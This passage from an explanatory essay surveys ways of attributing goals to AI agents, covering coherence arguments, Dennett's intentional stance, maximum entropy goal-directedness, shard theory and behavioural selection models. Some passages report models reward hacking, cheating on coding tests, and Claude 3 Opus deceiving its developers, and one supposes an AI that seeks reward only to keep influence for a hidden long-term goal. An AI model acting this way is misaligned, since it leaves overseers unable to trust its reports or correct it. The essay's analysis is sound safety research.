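| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
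| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David choose a pizza topping as a committee, and either can veto a swap. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The committee will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but it has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. If having no preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would both equal anchovy and so equal each other. Since the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom, no utility function fits its preferences. Yet no series of swaps can return it to a topping it gave up, because it never accepts a swap that makes either member worse off. Wentworth had earlier concluded that a committee of utility maximisers is a natural alternative to a single utility maximiser as a model of an agent.

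Thornley argues that no theorem rules this out. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites as the real argument, does cover them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley explains how an agent with incomplete preferences can escape the money pump used to argue for completeness. Suppose someone swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person has lost a dollar. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this rule, the person keeps the album because they have already turned down the egg with a dollar. Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what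 offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth withdrew the earlier conclusion. The pizza committee suffers no sure loss, but it misses a gain that both members want. Suppose that on 20 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With vetoes, nothing changes. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain 100 units of utility, but David would gain 40 from the switch to anchovy and lose 60 from the switch to pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one third. On average, anchovy then replaces mushroom on 20 evenings and pepperoni replaces anchovy on another 20, so they eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom on 20 fewer evenings and pepperoni on 20 more. Each gains an average of 20 units.

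Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them, and that the process stops only when a single utility function fits the agent. They present this as a sketch and list its weak points: the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract, they must agree about which offers are likely, and bargaining might break down.

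The example also depends on the committee refusing every swap across a gap. An agent that followed Thornley's rule could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, reaching the better pizza while keeping the gaps in its preferences. So the committee may miss the gain more because of its vetoes than because its preferences are incomplete.

### Which conditions the arguments reach

None of these arguments shows that an agent has a goal. As AI Impacts notes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, they apply only to things that have preferences their own choices might thwart. A program that just cycles through three moves has no such preferences, so it loses nothing by being inconsistent.

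If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory over an agreed set of outcomes, it has a single goal in the sense that it has one utility function, apart from the choice of scale and zero. The case for completeness is the weakest of the four, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, as Thornley points out. Computation is a further obstacle, since *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a proof that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that comply with the axioms, so it has to approximate.

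The arguments also give some support to stability. An agent that preferred yellow gems to red lines in one maze and red lines to yellow gems in the next could lose by paying for both swaps, unless it cared about the difference between the mazes. But training can correct such losses only where they occur. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent would have lost no reward by having inconsistent preferences between the coin and the right-hand end, and a decorrelation test examines choices between those two.

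## The view that goals are attributed because they predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having that goal. Nothing inside the system has to resemble a statement of the goal. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, for example, chooses as if he had put a price on a life, though he may never have thought of one. On Dennett's view, he can still have such a price.

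### Three ways to predict what something will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although the prediction may fail if the clock is faulty. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

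The intentional stance often narrows the possibilities without picking out a single action. In a typical chess position a player has many legal moves, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen have any merit.

The intentional stance works on people nearly all the time. It also works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants". Dennett accepts this, but has to explain why the stance doesn't work on everything. He considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is, and rejects the attribution because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its desire to match. The same objection applies to a utility function that rewards a robot for each twitch.

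Nobody can predict a person from physical details as an engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring, but Dennett argues that people's having desires doesn't depend on this limitation. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. If they see only the movements, they miss the fact that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but they don't decide whether its predictions succeed.

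### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts such a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, except that some dots have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes fewer. As more dots go wrong, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer makes the description shorter. For the CoinRun agent, "go right" is the rule, and any moves that don't fit it are the exceptions.

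The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple striped pattern and allows for a lot of errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both make money. Brown is right more often, but Jones puts less effort into each bet and can place more.

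Dennett then supposes that Jones and Brown have rival accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They usually make the same predictions. When they disagree, sometimes Jones is right and sometimes Brown is, and neither can find anything in his own failures that would improve his account. Dennett holds that in that case no deeper fact makes one account the true description of what she wants.

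This goes further than saying that two goals can fit the training data, since a new test, such as moving the coin, can distinguish between two such goals. Jones and Brown have already made different predictions and been about equally accurate. Dennett thought such ties hardly matter in practice for human beings, because people are so complex that radically different interpretations rarely fit them equally well. A maze agent does much less, so ties are more likely.

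On Dennett's view, someone testing an agent asks which goal best predicts its behaviour, and by how much, instead of which goal it has. If one goal predicts only slightly better than another, it matters little which one the tester attributes to the agent. If two goals tie on every test, the question of which one the agent really has may have no answer. Measuring how well a goal predicts also requires a baseline, which could be another goal, a rule that mentions no goal, or chance.

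### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out how to compare goals with rules. Langosco and colleagues later adapted their comparison of agents, which have a goal, with devices, which only follow a rule. In the original version, an agent usually takes one of the best actions for reaching its goal. Orseau and colleagues start by giving the two kinds of explanation equal odds, so that Bayes' rule becomes:

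P(agent | record) = P(record | agents) / (P(record | agents) + P(record | devices))

As in the later version, each probability on the right is an average over the candidate goals or rules. Simpler candidates can get more weight, which explains why the thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". But for the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while the goal is just to win at Go.

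The researchers tested the calculation on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, it had one of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent hypothesis. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the result still favoured the agent hypothesis.

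Orseau and colleagues' calculation classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. This shows only that a simple rule explains the triangle's path better than wanting a balloon does. Avoiding walls was not among the four candidate goals, though Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to do so.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When the agent hypothesis allowed only one goal for the whole route, it did far worse than the device hypothesis, because the route was a poor way of reaching either balloon. When the researchers let agents change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis did much better than the device hypothesis. So a test that allows only one goal can lead researchers to conclude that an agent with two goals has none.

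When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The probabilities of the two hypotheses have to add up to 100%, so one can get a high probability even when both predict poorly. Here both predicted the moves slightly worse than giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter at every step.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

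In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

To make such predictions, they need a model of how agents with that goal behave, including agents that are not very good at reaching it. For every possible level of success, they take the policy that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which gives the method its name. They then choose whichever of these model policies predicts the agent best:

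MEG = max over model policies m of E[ Σ ( log m(action | observation) − log(1 / number of possible actions) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the real agent observes and does.

Their example is a mouse at a fork, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. Suppose the mouse takes the cheese 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, each model policy picks a direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). A β of 0 means random choice, and an infinite β means always taking the cheese. The best fit is β = ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the model take the cheese 80% of the time as well. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the score is:

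0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

A low score per choice can still add up to strong evidence over many choices. If the mouse takes the cheese at eight forks out of ten, its record is about seven times as probable under the model as under random guessing. If it does so at 80 forks out of 100, the record is more than 200 million times as probable. A tester could then be almost certain that the cheese affects the mouse's choices, even though knowing this improves each prediction only modestly. "By how much" can therefore mean how well a goal predicts or how sure we are that it predicts anything.

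The same formula can compare rival goals. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a mouse is after the cheese or just prefers the right-hand side. These are the scores for four imaginary mice, in bits per choice:

| Mouse | Goal: cheese | Goal: right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the cheese 80% of the time on either side | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 1 |
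| Always takes cheese on the right, and takes cheese on the left 60% of the time | 0.28 | 0.12 |

If the cheese were always on the right, the mouse that always goes right would score 1 for both goals. A decorrelation test would separate the two goals here by putting the cheese on each side equally often.

The last mouse in the table gets the cheese 80% of the time overall, so its cheese score matches the second mouse's. But a utility function that values both the cheese and the right-hand side can score up to about 0.51 bits. On the predictive view, this mixture has a better claim to be the mouse's goal than cheese alone. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, though, because a function that can value each combination of cheese and side separately could fit any mouse at this fork. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that in the extreme case, where the goal may concern the agent's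 own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which is Shah's triviality objection again. They avoid this by measuring goals over other things, such as where the agent ends up.

### Cheese, this cheese or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They concede in a footnote that the formula gives this mouse a score of 0, and add that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze. A score of 0 seems right for a measure of evidence, since nothing the mouse does there could show whether it wants cheese. In another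 example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and they say that the verdict depends on how one sets up the model. But if utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, every policy does equally well, so the model predicts random choice and the score is again 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want the cheese now but not tomorrow. They argue that there is no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached.

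Sometimes a better test can distinguish them. Suppose the tester feeds the mouse before half of the trials. When hungry, it always takes the cheese, and when full, it turns left or right at random. It then takes the cheese 75% of the time overall, which gives "cheese" a score of 0.19 bits. "An end to hunger" scores 0.5 bits, because it predicts the hungry mouse's choices perfectly and correctly predicts that the full mouse will choose at random. A tester can also find out whether any cheese will do by replacing the piece the mouse has been chasing. If the mouse never meets a second piece, "cheese" and "this cheese" predict the same choices and get the same score, which is correct for that evidence.

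In other cases, the formula favours the narrower or nearer goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are related to some end only through a particular means, the agent scores at least as high for the means as for the end. So if the mouse is always hungry and can relieve its hunger only with cheese, it can't score higher for "an end to hunger" than for "cheese".

They found something similar in an experiment on a 4-by-10 grid. They calculated the best policy for reaching any square in a goal region, then widened the region in steps. As the region grew, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, because more policies would do well at that goal. But the best-fitting utility function still scored high, because the policy headed for the nearest squares in the region and looked like the policy of an agent that wanted only those. Anyone who thinks the agent's real goal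 was the whole region will count the narrower goal as a mistake. On Dennett's view, the narrower goal is a fair description until someone blocks the nearest squares and sees where the agent goes instead.

No finite set of tests can rule out every extra condition. Dennett's thermostat example suggests we should expect this. The thermostat has no concept of heat, and if someone connected it to a water tank, it would regulate the water level instead. As a system gains more ways of sensing and acting on the world, fewer interpretations fit it, until only one fits in practice, although others always remain possible in principle. The granularity problem therefore limits how specific an answer can be, but a tester may still be able to tell whether a mouse is after cheese or the right-hand side without knowing whether any cheese would do.

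Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice, where each one's best move depends on what the other does. They argue that modelling this mutual influence makes the calculation intractable. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, it is part of the first mouse's environment and the definition applies as before. The objection is stronger if each mouse reasons about the other's reasoning, and it could affect tests of AI systems that interact with people or with each other.

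They conclude that a score describes only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, saying that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables and can miss a goal that nobody thought to include. But once a tester has chosen the candidate goals and the environment, the score depends on what the agent does, so anyone who calculates the score for cheese of the third mouse in the table will get 0.

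Researchers might instead look for goals inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The tasks only involved sorting points into groups, so this is weak evidence about agents that act in an environment.

### Goals, planning and beliefs

An agent's behaviour depends on how well it plans as well as on what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for whatever turns a goal into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. They prove that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the goal. A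 mouse that always takes the cheese could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

- It wants cheese and always chooses the best way to get what it wants.
- It wants to avoid cheese and always chooses the worst way to get what it wants.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that leads to the cheese.

All three predict the same choice at every fork, so moving the cheese can't separate them.

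Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the strange descriptions as too complicated. Any combination of goal and planner has to generate the mouse's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fixed rule adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, and the cheese-hating mouse is the cheese-loving mouse with both the goal and the planner reversed. They expect a realistic account of a person's goals and biases to be more complicated than descriptions of these kinds. They measure simplicity by the length of a program in a "reasonable" computer language, but nobody has managed to define "reasonable", so they call some of their results semi-formal.

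To separate goals from defects in planning, researchers therefore need an assumption that doesn't come from observing behaviour. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers his estimate only as circumstances require, which rules out interpreting a mouse that always takes the cheese as trying and failing to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues' basic measure doesn't rule out this kind of interpretation, because it gives a mouse that takes the cheese 20% of the time the same score, 0.28 bits, as one that takes it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues also mention a variant that gives negative scores to agents that do worse than chance.

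Someone who only wants to predict the mouse as it is now can ignore the difference between the three descriptions, since they all give the same predictions. The difference matters if the planner might change. A mouse that wants to avoid cheese, for example, would start avoiding it if further training improved its planning.

Inferring a goal also requires assumptions about what the agent believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets us predict the third. We can usually guess that an animal wants to eat or to escape, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two can explain the same actions. Changing the prompt to test one of them may also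 change the other, because a model's apparent beliefs depend heavily on context.

The problem also arises in CoinRun. An agent that wants the coin and believes that coins are always at the far right will make the same moves as an agent that wants to go right. It would even continue through the permeable wall if it believed that the coin was further along. Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs count against this explanation. He normally attributes to an agent true beliefs about whatever it has observed that matters to its goals, and he requires a special explanation for any false belief. If the agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall wanted the coin, it would have to keep a false belief about the coin's location even with the coin in plain view, whereas the goal of going right explains the jumping without a false belief.

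MacDermott and colleagues' formula relies on a similar assumption, because it calculates expected utility from how the environment actually works. An agent that wanted the coin but had false beliefs about the level could score low for the goal "get the coin" and high for the goal of reaching wherever its mistake led it.

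## The view that agents have several motivations triggered by context

An agent's training history is also evidence about what it wants, and shard theory relies heavily on that evidence. The AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022, at first to explain how people come to value things. On this view, reward leaves an agent with several learned motivations, called shards. Each shard influences decisions strongly in some situations and weakly or not at all in others.

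### How reward strengthens a motivation

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the person's brain. A process called credit assignment then picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations, which forms a friendship shard.

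A common family of training methods for neural networks, called policy gradient methods, does something comparable. In the simplest version, the training algorithm changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after each action:

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(action | observation)

Here π(action | observation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. The reward only scales the change, and the network doesn't need to observe or represent the reward. The gradient also depends on the observation, so the update strengthens the computations that made the action more likely in that situation. The update affects behaviour in other situations only to the extent that the network uses the same computations there.

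Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the rule the robot was using to respond to the trash, perhaps something like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". If the robot later learns what the button does, the reward will not have strengthened any tendency to press it. Turner concludes that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward.

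A shard theorist therefore predicts what an agent will do from what it was doing, and where, when it earned reward. For example, Turner predicted that a maze agent that had always found cheese near the top-right corner during training would tend to go to that corner and would look for cheese more strongly once there.

Some evidence from language models suggests that training strengthens the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, 2025) found that a model can become more prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) even when every training outcome has the right label. The researchers generated answers under one prompt and trained the model to give them under another. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Training may have strengthened this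 interest in tests along with the correct answers. But the model learned by imitating selected answers rather than by trial and error, so the result bears on shard theory only indirectly.

Shard theorists say that active shards bid for plans, meaning that each one makes the kind of plan that led to its reinforcement more likely. A baby with one shard for juice and another for adult company may reach for a bottle, turn to an interesting adult and then reach for the bottle again. Unlike the members of Wentworth and Lorell's pizza committee, a shard needn't have a utility function or plan by itself.

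### What a shard is supposed to be

Pope and Turner gave no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Sympathetic critics have asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function limited to one context, or something else.

Whether shard theory is a separate view depends on what a shard is. If a shard is a small policy that maps situations to actions, an agent made of shards may have only heuristics and no goals. If a shard is a utility function that applies in one context, one larger utility function can describe the whole agent, just as one could describe the agent that wanted shields only when monsters were near.

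On a third reading, shards are loosely coupled subnetworks. Each produces some behaviour that earned reward in the past, and becomes more active the more the current situation resembles the ones where that behaviour was rewarded. Researchers can test this by disabling one subnetwork, which should remove one behaviour and leave the others mostly intact. The reading could easily be false. Each reward might adjust the whole network a little, so that no part belongs to any one behaviour. Or the competition might happen earlier, between interpretations of the situation, with the network working out a single action once it has settled on an interpretation.

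Evidence from other kinds of network is mixed. In image classifiers, researchers have found that features such as dog detectors are built from many lower-level features that other detectors also use, which looks more like one large circuit than several separate ones. In language models, they have isolated some circuits that do particular jobs. Neither finding settles how an agent trained by reward is organised.

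An agent might also behave as if it had several motivations even though its internals don't divide into parts that match them. Someone who holds Dennett's view can still describe such an agent in terms of shards, provided that doing so improves prediction. Shard theorists have suggested that this description might improve prediction by being shorter. A utility function that fits an agent in every situation may need a long and strange list of conditions, while two or three motivations, each tied to the circumstances in which training reinforced it, may fit nearly as well. This advantage disappears if the theorist chooses the circumstances after seeing the behaviour, because shards could then be made to fit any behaviour.

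### Selection by behaviour

A later model avoids some of these difficulties by specifying less about the inside of the agent. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use the term "cognitive pattern" for any computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Training selects among these patterns, so a pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that earns reward and loses influence if that behaviour earns less.

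They suggest that one could measure a pattern's influence in a given context by disabling it and seeing how much the AI's choices change:

influence = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ action probabilities with it)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a mouse at a fork turns towards visible cheese 80% of the time, but 50% of the time after an experimenter disables its cheese-seeking pattern. The pattern's influence at that fork is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2), or about 0.32 bits. At a fork without cheese, disabling the pattern changes nothing, so its influence is 0. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the formula only as an illustration, since disabling part of a network may not remove anything meaningful.

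Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to some result. This definition describes behaviour, and they don't claim that the AI contains a distinct mechanism for each motivation. They acknowledge that the definition can fit any behaviour, as Shah showed for utility functions. They count this flexibility as an advantage because it lets them describe goals and fixed habits in the same terms. But it also means that their model can't show that an agent has goals and can only help predict which ones training would favour.

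Their main example is an AI that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which is another network trained to judge quality. An AI that simply wanted reward would do as well as possible. So would an AI with two other motivations, one for passing tests and one for pleasing the judge, if it gave them the right weights. Suppose it has a choice between these two programs:

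| | Tests passed | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Program B | 7 | 6 | 13 |

If it values a passed test and a point from the judge equally, it will choose B, just as the reward-seeker does. If it values tests twice as much, it will value A at 21 and B at 20, so it will choose A and lose a point of reward. Training would then make it give more weight to the judge's points. Once the weighting is right, the two AIs make the same choices and training can't distinguish them. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a combination of motivations an optimal kludge. A third AI might want something in the distant future and seek reward only to keep its influence until then. It could also earn the maximum reward.

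The three can behave differently outside training. For example, developers could credibly offer the AI high reward for doing something useless. An AI that wants reward will accept, but the AI with the kludge has no particular reason to, unless the useless act also passes tests or pleases the judge.

### Sparse and context-dependent motivations

Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish two ways a motivation can matter only some of the time. A sparse motivation is always present but rarely affects behaviour. An AI may always want to pass faulty tests, for example, but this changes what it does only when a task contains one. A context-dependent motivation is one the AI has only in certain contexts. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced a model that tried to cheat in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

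An agent whose motivations are all sparse can have a single fixed ranking of outcomes. It always wants both coins and gems, and it goes for coins in one place and gems in another only because that is where they are. If a tester puts a coin and a gem side by side, the agent should choose the same one in every room. If its motivations instead depend on context, its choice may change from room to room, so we can say which object it prefers only for a given room.

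A motivation triggered by context is easy to confuse with one that is always present but relevant in only one context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that an older model, Claude 3 Opus, sometimes deceived its developers to protect animal welfare in conversations about animals and to protect its harmlessness in other conversations. They point out that the model might care about both in all of these conversations, even though its behavior may look context-dependent. To find out, a tester would have to make both concerns relevant in the same conversation and vary its topic.

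Both kinds make it easier for an odd motivation to survive training. A general motivation has to lead to reward nearly everywhere, while one that operates only in coding tasks with faulty tests has to lead to reward only in those tasks. A far wider range of motivations can meet that requirement, including fixed habits that don't aim at any outcome.

### Why varied training may favour general motivations

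But a piecemeal collection of motivations works badly on new kinds of task. An AI may have no motivation suited to a new task but still be able to work out which actions would earn more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training will then strengthen whatever leads the AI to act on that knowledge, such as a desire for reward itself. This happens more often when tasks change frequently.

A simplified calculation illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose an AI goes through 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among its tasks, and a motivation's strength grows by 1% in every round in which it helps to earn reward. A general motivation helps in every round, so it grows about 21,000-fold. A motivation that serves only one task grows only in that task's rounds. With one task, the two grow equally. With two tasks, the general motivation grows about 145 times as much as either specialised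 one. With ten tasks, it grows about 7,700 times as much, so it could start out thousands of times weaker and still come to dominate.

*Physics of RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed mathematical model. An AI that is initially less likely to think about reward needs more varied training before reward-seeking takes over, but enough variety can make up for a low starting probability. Both calculations assume that strengthening a general motivation in one task also strengthens it in the others. If "get reward in mazes" and "get reward in coding" use different parts of the network, each is a specialised motivation.

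Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to the way language models learn. Training on one text makes a model better at reproducing that text and at using general patterns of language, but only the patterns help with the next text. The comparison supports them only partly. A commenter on their post replied that larger language models also memorise more of their training texts word for word, so learning general patterns doesn't replace piecemeal knowledge.

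Mallen and Shlegeris also give reasons why a kludge of several motivations might survive training. Developers may use only a few scoring rules, in which case one motivation for each rule would be enough. A motivation tailored to its context may reach a decision faster than a general one, which has to work out what would earn reward, although an AI with a general goal could learn the same shortcuts. Training may also never find the general motivation. If an AI tries a trick early on, gets caught and loses reward, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates the same problem with a small model of training, in which the strategies an AI happens to try first can determine which solution it ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris say that their own model won't predict much if training depends heavily on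 chance events like these.

A maze agent that has only looked for cheese has had little of this pressure towards generality. The frontier language models of 2026, which developers train on many kinds of task, have had much more, so conclusions about the maze agent may not apply to them.

### Pressures towards a single goal

Shards might also interfere with each other's training. Someone with a well-developed concern for health may avoid walking past the candy store, so their craving for candy is triggered and reinforced less often. A shard that plans ahead can do this to one that only reacts. Suppose two such shards start with equal strength, and the probability of following each is proportional to exp(strength). If the planning shard's strength rises by 3 while the other's stays the same, the agent will follow the planning shard about 95% of the time. Over a long enough training run, an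 agent that started with many motivations could end up with only one that has much influence on its behavior.

An AI that reflects on its own motivations might decide which of them to keep. In a comment on Mallen and Shlegeris's post, Oliver Habryka objects that their model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on what powerful AIs want. Mallen and Shlegeris have since agreed that this is an omission, and possibly the model's most important one. In the post, they say that long chains of reasoning could produce preferences that have little to do with the behaviour that training rewarded.

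In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how such reflection might lead an agent to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a utilitarian may have begun with separate commitments to honesty, fairness and kindness, but now values each only as far as it increases welfare, and so would lie if lying increased welfare. Ngo criticises shard theory for overlooking value systematisation. Negotiation between shards may leave some of them with almost no power.

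A commenter asked why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that summarises them, when it could use the summary as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values often don't settle conflicts between them or questions such as what counts as a lie, and that a capable mind will try to repair the parts of its thinking that don't make sense. This gives the agent a reason to address conflicts, but it needn't adopt one broad value to do so. Another commenter pointed out that it could add an exception for each conflict as it arises, as a chess expert's rules gain detail and exceptions with experience.

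Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which an AI that values resources in general may end up valuing only money after training for a long time where money is the only resource. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains and so need simplicity less. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from human moral thinking, where the urge to systematise is unusually strong. Few people, for example, try to derive their taste in food from a single principle. Ngo accepts that the idea is speculative.

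If systematisation does happen, a test could cause it. Ngo suggests that an unfamiliar situation may set it off, and a decorrelation test puts the agent in one by design. The agent might enter the test with two motivations and settle on one because the test made them conflict.

Some critics think that shards result from weak training methods. Turner's argument was about policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the writer Gwern that with a broad range of other algorithms, the agent does pursue reward. AlphaZero, for example, plays board games by searching through possible moves for those most likely to win. Turner has also conceded that language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already be thinking about it when the first reward arrives, and training can then strengthen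 those thoughts.

One critic turned this objection into a bet about the maze agent, which had found the cheese in 69% of test mazes. The critic offered even odds that DreamerV3, a newer algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would produce an agent that found it in more than 90%, and predicted that later algorithms would look even more like pure reward maximisers. One of the researchers who had studied the original agent said a result above 90% would be somewhat surprising. Such a result would count against a strong attraction to the corner but wouldn't show that the new agent wanted reward. An agent with a single powerful shard for cheese would score just as well, because the cheese and the reward always come together in these mazes.

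### What would count against the view

Turner has described a result that would refute the claim about reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing its task when it could not have both, and do so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself. Such an agent might still have other motivations, but one would determine its behavior in almost every context.

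The claim that motivations depend on context needs a different test. Suppose a researcher trains an agent in a blue room that contains only gems and a red room that contains only coins, with equal reward for each. An agent with a fixed ranking of gems and coins can earn full reward in both rooms, and so can one that cares about gems only in the blue room and coins only in the red. The researcher then puts a gem and a coin in each room, equally far from the agent. Shard theory predicts that the agent will lean towards gems in the blue room and coins in the red one, and that its preference in a purple room will fall somewhere in between.

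If the agent's choices do shift in this way, a utility function that takes the room's colour as an input will also fit them. But shard theory would have predicted the direction of the shift from the training history, whereas someone fitting a utility function would have needed to see the choices first. Suppose instead that the agent prefers gems by the same margin in all three rooms, and that the result holds with new objects and newly trained agents. Then the contexts in which training reinforced a motivation don't determine where it is strong, and shard theory is wrong about those agents.

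## The view that behaviour can come from rules without a goal

An agent that moves to the gem in every room may not have gems as a goal. Reward may have trained it to follow a rule such as "move towards the shiny object", regardless of what happens when it gets there. The rule served an end in training, since following it earned reward, but the agent doesn't have to represent or pursue that end.

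Moving the coin in CoinRun can show whether an agent learned to go right or to get the coin, but not whether going right is a goal or a habit. To test this, a tester can leave everything in place and change what the outcome is worth to the agent. An agent that acts to get the outcome should then behave differently, while one that follows a rule should carry on as before. Psychologists have tested animals this way for more than 40 years.

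### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave some of the rats an aversion to the earned food, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. In a later test where pressing the lever produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

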